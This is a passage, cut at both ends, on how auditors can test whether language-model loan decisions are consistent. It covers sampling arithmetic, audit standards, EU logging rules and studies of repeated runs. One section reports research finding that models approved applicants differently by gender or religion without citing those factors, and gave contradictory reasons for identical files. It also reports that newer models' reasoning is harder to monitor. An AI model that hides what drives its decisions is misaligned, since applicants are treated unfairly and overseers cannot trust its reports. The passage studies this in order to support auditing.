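An auditor can learn a lot from such records. Suppose the lender paid out 38,000 loans during the year. The auditor can match each loan to an approval by the model or a sign-off by an underwriter, and any loan without a match bypassed the control. The auditor can also sort the records by model version, and might find that one version decided 41,000 applications and the next decided 19,000. If the change came after March, a test done in March covers only the older version. The auditor can even find wrong decisions. If the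 credit policy caps debt payments at 40% of income, a short program can recompute the ratio for every approved application, which would have been impractical with paper records.

### One decision per application

Decision records can be complete and in order even when chance decides the outcomes. Suppose a lender could use either of two models to assess 1,000 borderline applications. The first would approve the same 500 and refer the other 500 on every run, while the second would approve each application on half of its runs and refer it on the other half. Either model would leave the lender with 1,000 complete records, about 500 of them approvals, and an auditor who had only those records could not tell which model produced them.

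The lender normally decides each application once, but auditors want to know the disagreement rate, which is the chance that two runs of the same case give different decisions, averaged over cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count "refer" and "decline" together as "not approved". If a single run approves a particular application with probability p, the chance that one of two runs approves it and the other does not is 2p(1 − p).

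The records show the average of p, which is the approval rate, but not how p varies from one application to another. If the lender approved 70% of applications, p may have been 1 for those applications and 0 for the rest, in which case the disagreement rate is zero. Or p may have been 0.7 for every application, in which case the rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Any rate in between is also possible, and having 60,000 records instead of 6,000 does not narrow the range.

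Decision records can provide indirect evidence of consistency for groups in which almost everyone gets the same outcome. If the lender declined 9,950 of 10,000 applicants with a recent default, running the model twice on each file would produce a decline in one run but not the other for at most about 1% of the files (2 × 0.995 × 0.005), whatever caused the 50 exceptions. The auditor has to define the group by facts in the files, because a group picked by outcome would look consistent however the model behaved. For borderline applications, where outcomes are mixed and inconsistency is most likely, this upper limit is too high to be useful.

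### Applications that come in twice

Some applicants reapply with identical documents. Suppose the auditor compares the stored files and finds 300 such repeat applications, 9 of which (3%) got a different decision the second time.

This is evidence about repetition, and it has advantages a planned test may lack. The runs took place on the lender's usual servers, under ordinary traffic, on dates spread over the year, and nobody at the lender knew they would serve as a test. Allowing for chance, 9 reversals in 300 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 5.6% for applications of this kind. Even the low end would be hard to reconcile with the standards' description of a program that gives the same result for the same input.

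Before using the figure, the auditor has to check whether anything besides the application changed between the two decisions in each pair. The credit check or model version may be different, or the payslip may have passed the three-month limit. Suppose the credit check had changed for 40 of the 300 pairs, including 2 of the 9 reversals. The auditor should drop all 40 pairs, because dropping only the 2 reversals would make the model look more consistent than it was. That leaves 7 reversals in 260 pairs, or 2.7%. This correction is possible only if the lender's records include the credit checks.

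Selection is a harder problem. Approved applicants have no reason to apply again, so the repeats come mostly from people whom the lender declined. Suppose they all do. When two runs of an application disagree and one of them is "decline", the decline is equally likely to come first or second. Resubmissions reveal only the cases where it came first. To estimate the rate for all applications, the auditor therefore multiplies the reversal rate by the share of applications that the lender declines, and doubles the result:

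disagreement rate = 2 × share declined × reversal rate among resubmissions

A reversal rate of 3% implies a disagreement rate of 1.8% if the lender declines 30% of applications, and 4.2% if it declines 70%. The reversal rate can therefore overstate or understate the disagreement rate. Over 60,000 applications, the two estimates differ by about 1,400 people.

The formula misses applications that switch between "approve" and "refer", because neither outcome is a decline. It also assumes that all declined applicants are equally likely to reapply. Someone who thinks they narrowly missed is probably more likely to reapply than someone with three recent defaults, which would put too many borderline files among the 300 and push the figure up. But if the lender's system retrieves the applicant's history, the model may receive its own earlier decision along with the file and copy it, which would push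 the figure down.

Accidental duplicates avoid most of this problem because both runs start before anyone knows the outcome. They occur when an applicant presses the button twice or the lender's software resends a request after a delay. The runs are only seconds apart, however, so they provide little evidence about differences between March and November, and many systems discard the second request or return the stored answer. The auditor should still ask for these duplicates, since they require no new runs. Repeats of either kind also help in planning deliberate repeat runs, for which the auditor can choose applications without regard to their outcome.

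### Stored information and audit evidence

Inspecting documents is a recognised way to test a control when the documents contain enough evidence to settle the claim. For example, a manager's signature on a loan form is good evidence that the manager signed that loan. But a record of one decision cannot show consistency, because consistency is a relation between two decisions on the same case.

For US listed companies, paragraph .B9 of the PCAOB standard AS 2201 requires the auditor to test a selected control directly. Error-free accounts do not count as such a test, but the auditor should consider them when assessing risk and deciding how much testing the control needs. For the lender, a year with few bad loans and few complaints could justify a smaller test of the model. By the same reasoning, 60,000 tidy records could also justify a smaller test, but neither kind of evidence could replace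 the test.

The standard also limits how far an auditor can rely on a supplier's documents. Companies that process data for others often commission a report on their own controls from another auditor. Under paragraph .B20, such a report gives no evidence that the controls worked unless it includes tests, their results and the other auditor's opinion on them. This would apply to the model's provider if its service counts as part of the lender's information system for financial reporting, which seems likely when the model approves loans. Even a report with tests might cover only access and security. Under the same paragraph, the auditor can instead examine how the audited company independently re-performs selected items that the supplier processed. For a language model, this is close to running loan applications again.

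The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (2026) would distinguish more sharply between information and audit evidence. As the AUASB summarises the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. Until then, the lender's 60,000 stored records would be only information. The auditor would have to evaluate their relevance and reliability, whereas the current standard only requires the auditor to consider them. For reliability, the auditor would also have to test the controls over the information or carry out other procedures.

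The draft lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter for their purpose rather than treat the list as a checklist. For the lender's records, accuracy might mean that the logged credit check matches the credit bureau's own copy. Completeness would mean that every application has a record, and authenticity would mean that nobody edited the log afterwards. Auditors would also ask whether the 300 resubmissions are biased.

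Records could pass on all five and still fail on relevance, because even a perfectly reliable record of a single decision is not evidence of whether the model would make the same decision again. The IAASB (2026) describes the changes as partly a response to the digital environment. The draft is still open for comment.

### Stated reasons

The lender might reply that its records include the model's reasoning as well as outcomes. The model writes out this reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it decides. The lender could argue that if the reasoning applies the credit policy properly, the model would reach the same decision again.

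A recorded reason, even a completely truthful one, does not show that the model would make the same decision again. A model might approve an application on one run because the income is steady and refer it on the next because the employer's letter has no signature. Each reason could accurately describe its own run. To predict a repeat from a reason, the auditor would have to know that the model would give each fact the same weight next time, which is what the auditor is trying to establish.

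Truthful reasons would still help an auditor see how the model treats different files, which nobody can read from its numbers. Researchers call reasons faithful if they reflect what drove the answer. Two studies from the same 2026 machine learning conference tested whether reasons were faithful in different ways.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change models' decisions but that the models don't mention. One of their tasks used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. A language model suggested factors that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing, and edited the applications into pairs of versions meant to differ only in one factor. The researchers compared the approval rates for the two versions. When the two versions in a pair received different decisions, they checked whether the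 model had given the factor as a reason. They counted a factor as unstated if it appeared as a reason in no more than 30% of those cases.

Five of the seven models approved women more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, without giving gender as a reason. Two models approved formally worded applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one of these cases, the two applications had identical finances. The stated reason for rejecting one was that its debt-to-income ratio was too serious a concern, while the stated reason for approving the other was that the applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. An auditor who read either record alone would have found a sensible reason for the decision.

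The method seems to work. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model's instructions, the method detected 85% of them, and it raised no false alarms over biases the model stated openly. But the edits sometimes changed more than the intended factor, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason.

A more important limitation here is that each model judged each version only once, so some of the flips may have been ordinary variation between runs. Chance flips go in both directions and tend to cancel out in the approval rates, so the 3.7-point figure is fairly reliable. But they still count in the citation rate, even though a model is right not to cite religion when chance caused the flip. The 12.4% figure may therefore make the stated reasons look less faithful than they were.

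Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether explanations help an observer to predict what a model will do. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. For each question they found a similar case that differed in at most two features. Five other models then had to predict the answer to the similar case, first without the original explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

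gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's stated reasons contain some information about it that an outsider could not have guessed.

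However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, saying that it should not actively intervene. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men despite that principle. Each dilemma was run only once, so the switch could have been due to chance, but this is less likely because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

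The two studies are compatible. An explanation that correctly names debt and income will predict most loan decisions, even if it leaves out a factor that shifts 4 decisions in 100. It is good enough for a general understanding of the model but a poor basis for ruling out a disagreement rate of 3%, because explanations can omit small effects without anyone noticing.

The models in both experiments are now about a year old or older, and newer ones may write out less of their reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026 about how well an overseer can monitor a model through its written reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind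 called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. None of the three published all five measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, including faithfulness scores.

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold the full reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models, so the lender may only be able to store a summary. It should keep that summary, because an auditor can still compare the facts in it with the payslips, and declined applicants need an explanation.

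### What the EU requires lenders to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article lists some of what the logs must contain, including the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for credit decisions. Once the duty applies in December 2027, a lender could plausibly comply with logs that omit the retrieved passages.

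In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment, and treat these logs and the Act's rules on technical documentation as part of its legal basis. They also name poor logging as one of the main organisational obstacles to AI audits, which a legal duty to log should reduce. That duty makes an audit possible, but Article 12 does not require anyone to submit the same case twice. Article 9 requires tests of whether a system performs consistently for its purpose, but a lender could read this, like Article 15, as requiring steady overall performance.

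Log retention could cause problems sooner. The Act generally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, although other laws, including banking laws, may require longer. An auditor who starts auditing the previous calendar year in January would need logs from March that are already ten months old. The auditor should agree on a longer retention period with the lender before the year begins, because nobody can recreate a missing log.

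### Policies without tests

Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room*, an article in the trade publication Compliance Week, that most organisations now have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. When something goes wrong, internal auditors often find the error only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

The available figures are consistent with this, though they concern governance in general. The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026 for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). Of these, 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. Only 20% had a tested plan for responding to an AI failure, although nearly three in four were giving AI agents access to their data and processes. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for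 IT auditors and security professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident.

Grant Thornton sells advice on these matters, and people who are not very confident may still have some confidence. Confidence is also weak evidence of readiness. Among organisations that had fully integrated AI into their work, 74% were very confident of passing, compared with 7% of those still running pilots. The more experienced group may have built better controls or may simply be used to its systems. A firm may also have tested its incident plan without ever running the same decision twice.

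A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), documents an extreme case of paperwork without testing. The FDA had inspected a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records. The company had not reviewed these documents as the rules require. It had also sold its products without process validation, which establishes whether a manufacturing process can deliver the same quality in every batch. The company told inspectors it had not known that validation was required because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

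The agents in this case drafted documents and made no decisions about individual batches. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, so the company's problems went beyond AI. But the company had not done the validation that would have tested consistency, and written specifications could not replace that test. The FDA also criticised the company for accepting its suppliers' certificates of analysis without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. A lender would make a similar mistake if it relied on its model provider's test results without running any of its own loan applications through the model.

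## Re-running decisions: how many cases, how many repeats

The auditor can test repetition directly by putting applications through the lender's model again and comparing the outcomes. The work goes in this order:

1. Set the tolerance, which is the highest disagreement rate the auditor will accept. It depends on how much harm a reversed decision does, and the auditor sets it before seeing any results.
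2. Draw applications at random from the year's 60,000, and add extra borderline ones.
3. Freeze the conditions that the lender can fix, by supplying the stored instructions, passages, credit check and date, and record the rest.
4. Run each application at least twice.
5. Compare the outcomes (approve, refer or decline) and ignore differences in wording.
6. Investigate every disagreement.

A test like this can make the model look more consistent than it is. The service may return a stored answer to a repeated request, so the lender has to switch that feature off. Two runs a few seconds apart can also miss variation that appears only over days. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (models reached through particular services), repeating each request five times on each of two days.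 Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label in all five runs on a given day, but one or two requests got a different label the next day. The auditor should therefore spread the runs across different days and hours.

The software that extracts the outcome from the model's text can hide disagreements too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that the test software recorded a default outcome whenever it could not find one in the text, and that the records do not show where this happened. Two unreadable answers would then count as agreement. The auditor should treat "no readable outcome" as a separate outcome.

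Running each case twice is a better test of consistency than comparing one new run with the lender's original decision. If the original dates from March and the new run from November, a difference between them could come from a change in conditions that nobody recorded. The original can still serve as a third run. If nothing has changed since March, it will differ from a new run about as often as the two new runs differ from each other. If it differs clearly more often, that suggests conditions have changed.

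### How many cases

Suppose the lender's disagreement rate is p. An application drawn at random then gets the same outcome in two runs with probability 1 − p, and all n applications in a sample do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this probability to be small, at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Confidence | Disagreement rate to rule out | Cases needed if none disagree |
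|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 22 |
| 95% | 5% | 59 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 |

If an auditor re-runs 59 cases, a model with a 5% disagreement rate has slightly less than a 5% chance of showing no disagreements. The population size hardly matters, so 59 cases would work about as well for 6,000 applications as for 60,000.

Suppose that, unknown to the auditor, the lender's model gives 96% of applications the same decision every time. The other 4% are unstable, with a flip probability, q, of 0.3, which is the chance that a single run departs from that application's usual decision. Two runs of an unstable application disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. The disagreement rate over all applications is 4% of that, or 1.68%. If the lender ran the whole year's applications twice, about 1,000 applicants would get two different decisions.

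If two runs disagree on 1.68% of applications, an auditor who runs 59 applications twice will still see no disagreement 37% of the time, because 0.9832⁵⁹ is 0.37. That result supports the claim that the disagreement rate is below 5%, which is true, but not the claim that the model is consistent. A report that mentions the 59 matches but not the 5% limit will mislead most readers. With 299 applications, the chance of seeing no disagreement falls to 0.6%.

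The same arithmetic can work against the lender. If the tolerance is 5%, a rate of 1.68% is comfortably within it, yet 63% of samples of 59 will contain at least one disagreement and fail a test that allows none. A larger sample can allow some disagreements and still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%:

| Disagreements allowed | Cases needed | Chance that this lender passes |
|---|---|---|
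| 0 | 59 | 37% |
| 1 | 93 | 54% |
| 4 | 181 | 81% |

The auditor has to choose one of these plans before the test, because starting with 59 cases and adding more after each disagreement gives an inconsistent model several chances to pass.

Auditors are used to small samples because each item in a traditional test takes a person's time. A script can re-run automated decisions by submitting 300 or 3,000 applications twice, and people need to investigate only the disagreements. At a disagreement rate of 1.68%, 3,000 applications would produce about 50 cases to investigate.

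### Many cases twice or few cases often

For a case with flip probability q and two possible outcomes, all N runs agree with probability:

q^N + (1 − q)^N

If q is 0.1, two runs agree 82% of the time, five runs all agree 59% of the time, and sixteen all agree only 19% of the time. More repeats therefore expose more of the unstable cases in the sample. However, a random sample of 59 applications has about a 9% chance of containing none of the lender's unstable 4%, and repeats cannot expose cases outside the sample.

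An auditor limited to 600 runs could test 300 applications twice each or 60 applications ten times each. For this lender, the standard error of the estimated disagreement rate (the estimate's typical distance from the true rate) would be 0.7 percentage points with 300 applications and 1.1 with 60. To estimate how many applicants the inconsistency affects, the auditor should use more applications and fewer repeats.

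Running a few cases many times shows how the instability is spread across cases. A rate of 1.68% could also arise if every application had a flip probability of about 0.85%. Two runs per application cannot distinguish this from the lender's actual mix, in which the instability is confined to 4% of applications. The lender can send that 4% to an underwriter, but could not single out a group to send if every application were equally unstable.

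Running each application 20 times would show whether the instability is spread evenly or concentrated in a few applications. At least one flip would appear in about 16% of applications if it were even, and in about 4% if it were concentrated. A method that needs fewer runs is to run many applications twice, then run only those whose two decisions differed another 20 times. An application with a flip probability of 30% would depart from its usual decision about 6 times in 20, while one with a flip probability of 0.85% would probably not depart at all. The individual estimates are rough, since 6 departures in 20 are compatible with any flip probability from 12% to 54%, but they are precise enough to distinguish 30% from 0.85%.

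Some evidence suggests that inconsistent decisions are usually concentrated in certain cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeatedly picked the better of two answers in 29 tasks. Many tasks got the same verdict every time, while others got nearly even splits. The study was small and ran the models at temperature 1, so disagreements between repeat runs of the lender's own system would be better evidence.

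The number of repeats also changes the headline figure. The lender's model, with no change in its behaviour, could produce any of these:

| Measure | Result for the lender | Applicants a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run departs from the usual decision | 1.2% | 720 |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 1.68% | 1,008 |
| Share of cases with any change in five runs | 3.3% | 1,990 |
| Share of cases with any change in ten runs | 3.9% | 2,330 |

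Complete agreement also falls with more repeats in real data. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model scored 11,020 texts three times. Any two runs gave the same score for 87% of the texts, but all three did so for only 80.9%. Khatchadourian uses a formula like the one above to argue that systems should be compared only at the same number of repeats. With a flip probability of 0.1, complete agreement falls from 73% over three runs to 43% over eight.

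For the lender, the disagreement rate over two runs is the most useful headline figure because it does not depend on how many repeats the auditor made. If an application had N runs and k of them gave the less common of two outcomes, its share of disagreeing pairs is 2k(N − k) / (N(N − 1)). An application with "refer" in 3 of 10 runs has a share of 47%. Averaging these shares over a random sample of applications gives the disagreement rate.

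### Choosing borderline cases

Borderline applications are worth running more times because they probably produce most of the disagreements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Jev judged five times whether each piece of work met marking criteria. On one set of chemistry answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and every change occurred where the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off.

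The extra cases would distort the overall rate if the auditor pooled them with the others. Suppose the auditor classes 3,000 applications (5%) as borderline, because the debt ratio is close to the policy's limit or the income documents conflict. The auditor tests 100 of these and finds 30 disagreements, then tests 300 of the remaining 57,000 and finds 1. Pooling gives 31 in 400, or 7.8%. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of the year's applications, which gives 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.33%, or 1.8%.

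A few trial runs do not reliably identify borderline cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) looked for requests that a DeepSeek model approved between 25% and 75% of the time. It selected 65 requests based on four runs each, but only 24 of them stayed in that range over 34 further runs per request. With four runs, a single odd result is enough to put a case at 25% or 75%. A case with a flip probability of just 0.1 has a 34% chance of producing at least one odd result in four runs, so many fairly stable cases are selected by chance.

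The auditor can avoid this by using facts in the file to choose borderline cases. If trial runs are the only practical way to find them, the auditor should leave those runs out of the estimate and base it on new ones.

### What to do with a disagreement

When the two decisions in a pair differ, the auditor should first check whether the conditions were the same, because a retrieval program may have returned a different passage despite the attempt to freeze it. If it did, the auditor should look for the same fault in the pairs that agreed and, as with the resubmitted applications, treat all affected pairs alike by repeating them.

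If the conditions match, the next step is to compare the two outputs and find where they differ. The model may have counted a bonus as salary in only one run, which the lender could fix by stating in its instructions how to treat bonuses. In another pair, the model may have found the same facts but weighed them differently, which is harder to fix. Someone who knows the credit policy should also judge whether it permits both outcomes.

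A disagreement still counts even if it can be explained. If the lender corrects its instructions, the auditor needs a new sample to test the corrected system, and the old result still applies to the months before the correction.

### When the agreement could be chance

A high rate of agreement is less impressive when nearly every case gets the same outcome. If a lender approved 97% of applications entirely at random, two runs would still agree on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

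κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated runs would agree if each kept its own approval rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the random lender would score 0.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 research records for a review. Both runs kept 454 records and both rejected 583, while the first run alone kept 39 and the second alone kept 55. The totals kept, 493 and 509, differ by only 16, although the runs disagreed on 94 records. Overall, they agreed on 91.7%. Since the first run kept 43.6% of records and the second 45.0%, they would be expected to agree on 50.6% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.917 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.83. Even with agreement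 this high, 29 of the 316 records that belonged in the review were kept in one run and rejected in the other.

Kappa is undefined when a system makes the same decision in every case, a problem an auditor of credit decisions could easily encounter. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 real credit applications to a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, five times each. At temperature 0, the model gave each application the same decision in the same words every time. It also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom an earlier scoring model had declined. Expected agreement is then 100%, and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. The auditor should always report the number of approvals, referrals and declines beside the rate of agreement, because these counts show the problem immediately.

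Kappa cannot replace the disagreement rate either, because it also depends on the approval rate. If we count only "approve" and "not approve", a disagreement rate of 1.68% gives a kappa of 0.97 for a lender that approves half its applicants and 0.71 for one that approves 97%. About 1,000 applicants a year would be affected in both cases. Kappa is useful for checking whether the model distinguishes between applicants at all, or for comparing models whose approval rates differ.

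When the output is a score, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between runs with the variation between cases. It can be high even when many individual scores change. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked the exams of 435 students four times. The correlation was 0.99 out of a possible 1, but only 49% of the students got the same total every time. Small changes in a total may not change who passes, so the study assessed pass and fail decisions separately. A lender that turns a score into a decision would have to do the same.

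### The 480 runs at IBM

In *LLM Output Drift*, the best-known study of repeated runs in finance, IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large US banks using retrieved passages, writing short client messages with a compulsory disclaimer, and turning plain-language questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for a total of 480 runs.

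The main measure was the share of identical outputs. The study counted outputs as identical only if their edit distance was zero, meaning that not a single character differed. These were the results at temperature 0:

| Model | Questions on reports | Client messages | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
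| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The numbers in the models' names, where given, are their sizes in billions of parameters (the values adjusted in training). At temperature 0.2, the two small models fell to 56.3% and 87.5% on the report questions but stayed at 100% on the other two tasks. Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that larger models are less consistent. They recommended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work such as credit decisions, and classed GPT-OSS-120B as non-compliant "regardless of configuration".

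The gap between the small models and GPT-OSS-120B is too large to be chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, 2 matches in 16 give a 95% interval of 3.5% to 36.0%, far below the small models' interval, which starts at 80.6%. But the small models' 16 matches out of 16 are weak support for calling a model ready for audit, because they are compatible with a true rate near 81%, at which almost one output in five would differ. Even the perfect score is in some doubt, because IBM's *Research Papers*, a summary on the project's website, gives 93.75% for small models on the report questions, which would be 15 matches in 16.

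The figures also describe text, but a bank that makes decisions would care more about the outcome, and none of the tasks asked a model to decide a case. A model can change most of its texts and few of its answers, as the mathematics problems in Xin and colleagues' experiment showed. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* uses separate measures for agreement on the raw output and agreement on the answer extracted from it. GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% does not show whether the model would have done much better on the second measure.

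The design also runs only a few cases, many times each. This shows how reliably particular prompts produced the same text, which is useful for comparing settings, but not what share of a bank's varied applications would get different decisions.

The conclusion about size is the weakest. The five models also differed in developer and design, and only one had 120 billion parameters. Qwen ran locally in Ollama, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. Granite was perfectly consistent on the same service as the larger models, so the choice of service alone does not explain the results. But a cloud service can give each model its own hardware, software and traffic, and the study did not separate the effects of these from the effect of size. "Regardless of configuration" is also too strong. The study tried two temperatures, and GPT-OSS-120B's consistency on database queries rose to 31.3%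 at the higher one, though with 16 runs that rise could be chance.

Other evidence counts against size as the cause. Qwen3-235B, almost twice as large as GPT-OSS-120B, produced 1,000 identical texts after Thinking Machines Lab replaced its calculation routines. IBM's *Output Drift in Financial LLMs Workshop* reports an outside replication that found that consistency was "model-specific, not size-based". In that replication, Mistral-7B scored 33% on the report questions, less than half of what Llama, a model ten times larger, had scored.

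Another group at IBM found the opposite pattern, with a larger model answering more consistently than a smaller one. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called an answer consistent if at least nine runs matched. At a temperature of 0.3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent on 79% of the general-knowledge questions and a 70-billion-parameter one on 98%. At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 50% and 94%.

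The two results conflict less than they appear to. At temperature 0, a text changes when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable and their order reverses. At a higher temperature, a single-letter answer changes when the model gives a substantial probability to another letter, which a stronger model probably does less often. Neither study supports a rule that lenders should choose a model by size. Khatchadourian's later work on agents is more careful on this point. *Replayable Financial Agents* states that its comparisons do not separate the causes, and *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) says that differences in providers and settings rule out a ranking of model designs.

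### Hiring, triage and credit

Newer studies have re-run actual decisions. Some models never changed a decision between runs, while a small model deciding on credit gave something other than its usual decision in 14% of runs.

In a hiring study, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had four models assess 572 CVs seven times each. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are ordinary language models, while Jev and Laya are decision models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. GPT-6 Luna departed from a CV's usual label, "fit" or "not fit", in 5.6% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.7% and Jev in 0.7%. Laya gave each CV the same label every time.

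The shortlists were much less stable than the labels. In an average run, GPT-6 Luna's shortlist lost 29.6% of the candidates who belonged in its top five, and GPT-6.1 Sol's lost 18.3%. A small change in score can push a candidate below a close rival, and the language models' coarse scores produced many ties. The lender judges each applicant separately, so this instability would affect it only if it began ranking applicants for limited funds.

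Two studies tested triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) ran 499 short case descriptions twice through Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0, and 2 got a different urgency level the second time. *ALLMTS* (2026) compared four methods on 50 scenarios with ten runs each. The least consistent method, which used web search, changed its answer on 13 scenarios. Some of those changes may have occurred because the searches returned different results, so the input was not the same.

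| Study | Decision | Cases and runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EQUITRIAGE* | Urgency of a patient | 499 cases, 2 runs | 0.4% of pairs differed |
| *ALLMTS*, web search | Urgency of a patient | 50 cases, 10 runs | 26% of cases changed at least once |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Whether a CV fits a job | 572 cases, 7 runs | 0% to 5.6% of runs departed from the usual label |
| Suzuki | Whether documents meet a requirement | 70 cases, 5 runs a day | 0% to 13.7% chance that two runs differ |
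| Han, small model at its default temperature | Credit | 32 cases, 5 runs | 14% of runs departed from the usual decision |

The figures are easier to compare as disagreement rates. The 26% for web search counts any change in ten runs and could correspond to a disagreement rate as low as 5%, while the 14% for the small credit model corresponds to at least 18%. GPT-6 Luna's 5.6% in hiring corresponds to between 7.5% and 11.2%. Suzuki measured 10.3% and 13.7% for the same model through two services, on a task unrelated to CVs. The Gemini Flash models were very stable in both triage and document assessment. The studies therefore agree fairly well about particular models.

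Suzuki and Han agree less about Claude. Suzuki found an 8% chance that two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 would give different labels. Han ran the earlier Claude Opus 5 on 32 invented financial cases, 30 times each, and only 1 of the 960 runs departed from the usual decision. In that run, the model referred a credit applicant because of a single late payment, though it approved the same applicant in the other 29. The versions and settings differ, but the cases probably matter more. Suzuki's requests contained up to 500,000 characters of device documents in which the answer might be unclear, while Han wrote cases with known answers. Han sensibly presents the odd run as a counterexample rather than an estimate, given only 32 cases. The lender's files, with their scanned letters and irregular incomes, are probably closer to Suzuki's requests.

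Suzuki also tested two remedies. When the models were set to reason less, the number of requests with changing labels rose in seven of the eight deployments that allowed it. Changing how the server ran the model helped. With batch-invariant routines, the open model Gemma 4 31B returned 700 identical outputs over two days. Without those routines, when requests arrived eight at a time, its text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and its label on 5.

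Decision models are another possible remedy, and the tests so far are encouraging. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to five such models. Four repeated every decision and the fifth repeated 96%. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the model Clef answered each of the 1,273 questions the same way in its first two runs. Microsoft-Decision-1 changed 40 answers between its second and third runs, but its score moved by only one question because 15 answers went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

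By the formula for a sample without disagreements, 50 matching pairs are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 5.8%, or about 3,500 of the lender's applicants a year. For 1,273 matching pairs, the limit is 0.24%, or about 140 applicants. Both limits hold only for cases like those in the test, so a lender that switched to Clef would still have to test it on its own applications. It would also need another way to produce the specific reasons it must give declined applicants, because a decision model doesn't write them.

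## Testing agents that decide in several steps

So far the lender's model has received a complete file and returned an outcome. Suppose the lender replaces it with an agent, a system in which a language model takes several steps and uses tools before deciding. Applicants now supply only their details and their consent. The agent orders the credit check, downloads bank statements, looks up the employer, searches the credit policy and stops when it has enough information to decide. The possible outcomes are still approve, refer and decline, but two runs can now differ in the steps the agent takes as well as in the outcome.

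### How variation builds up

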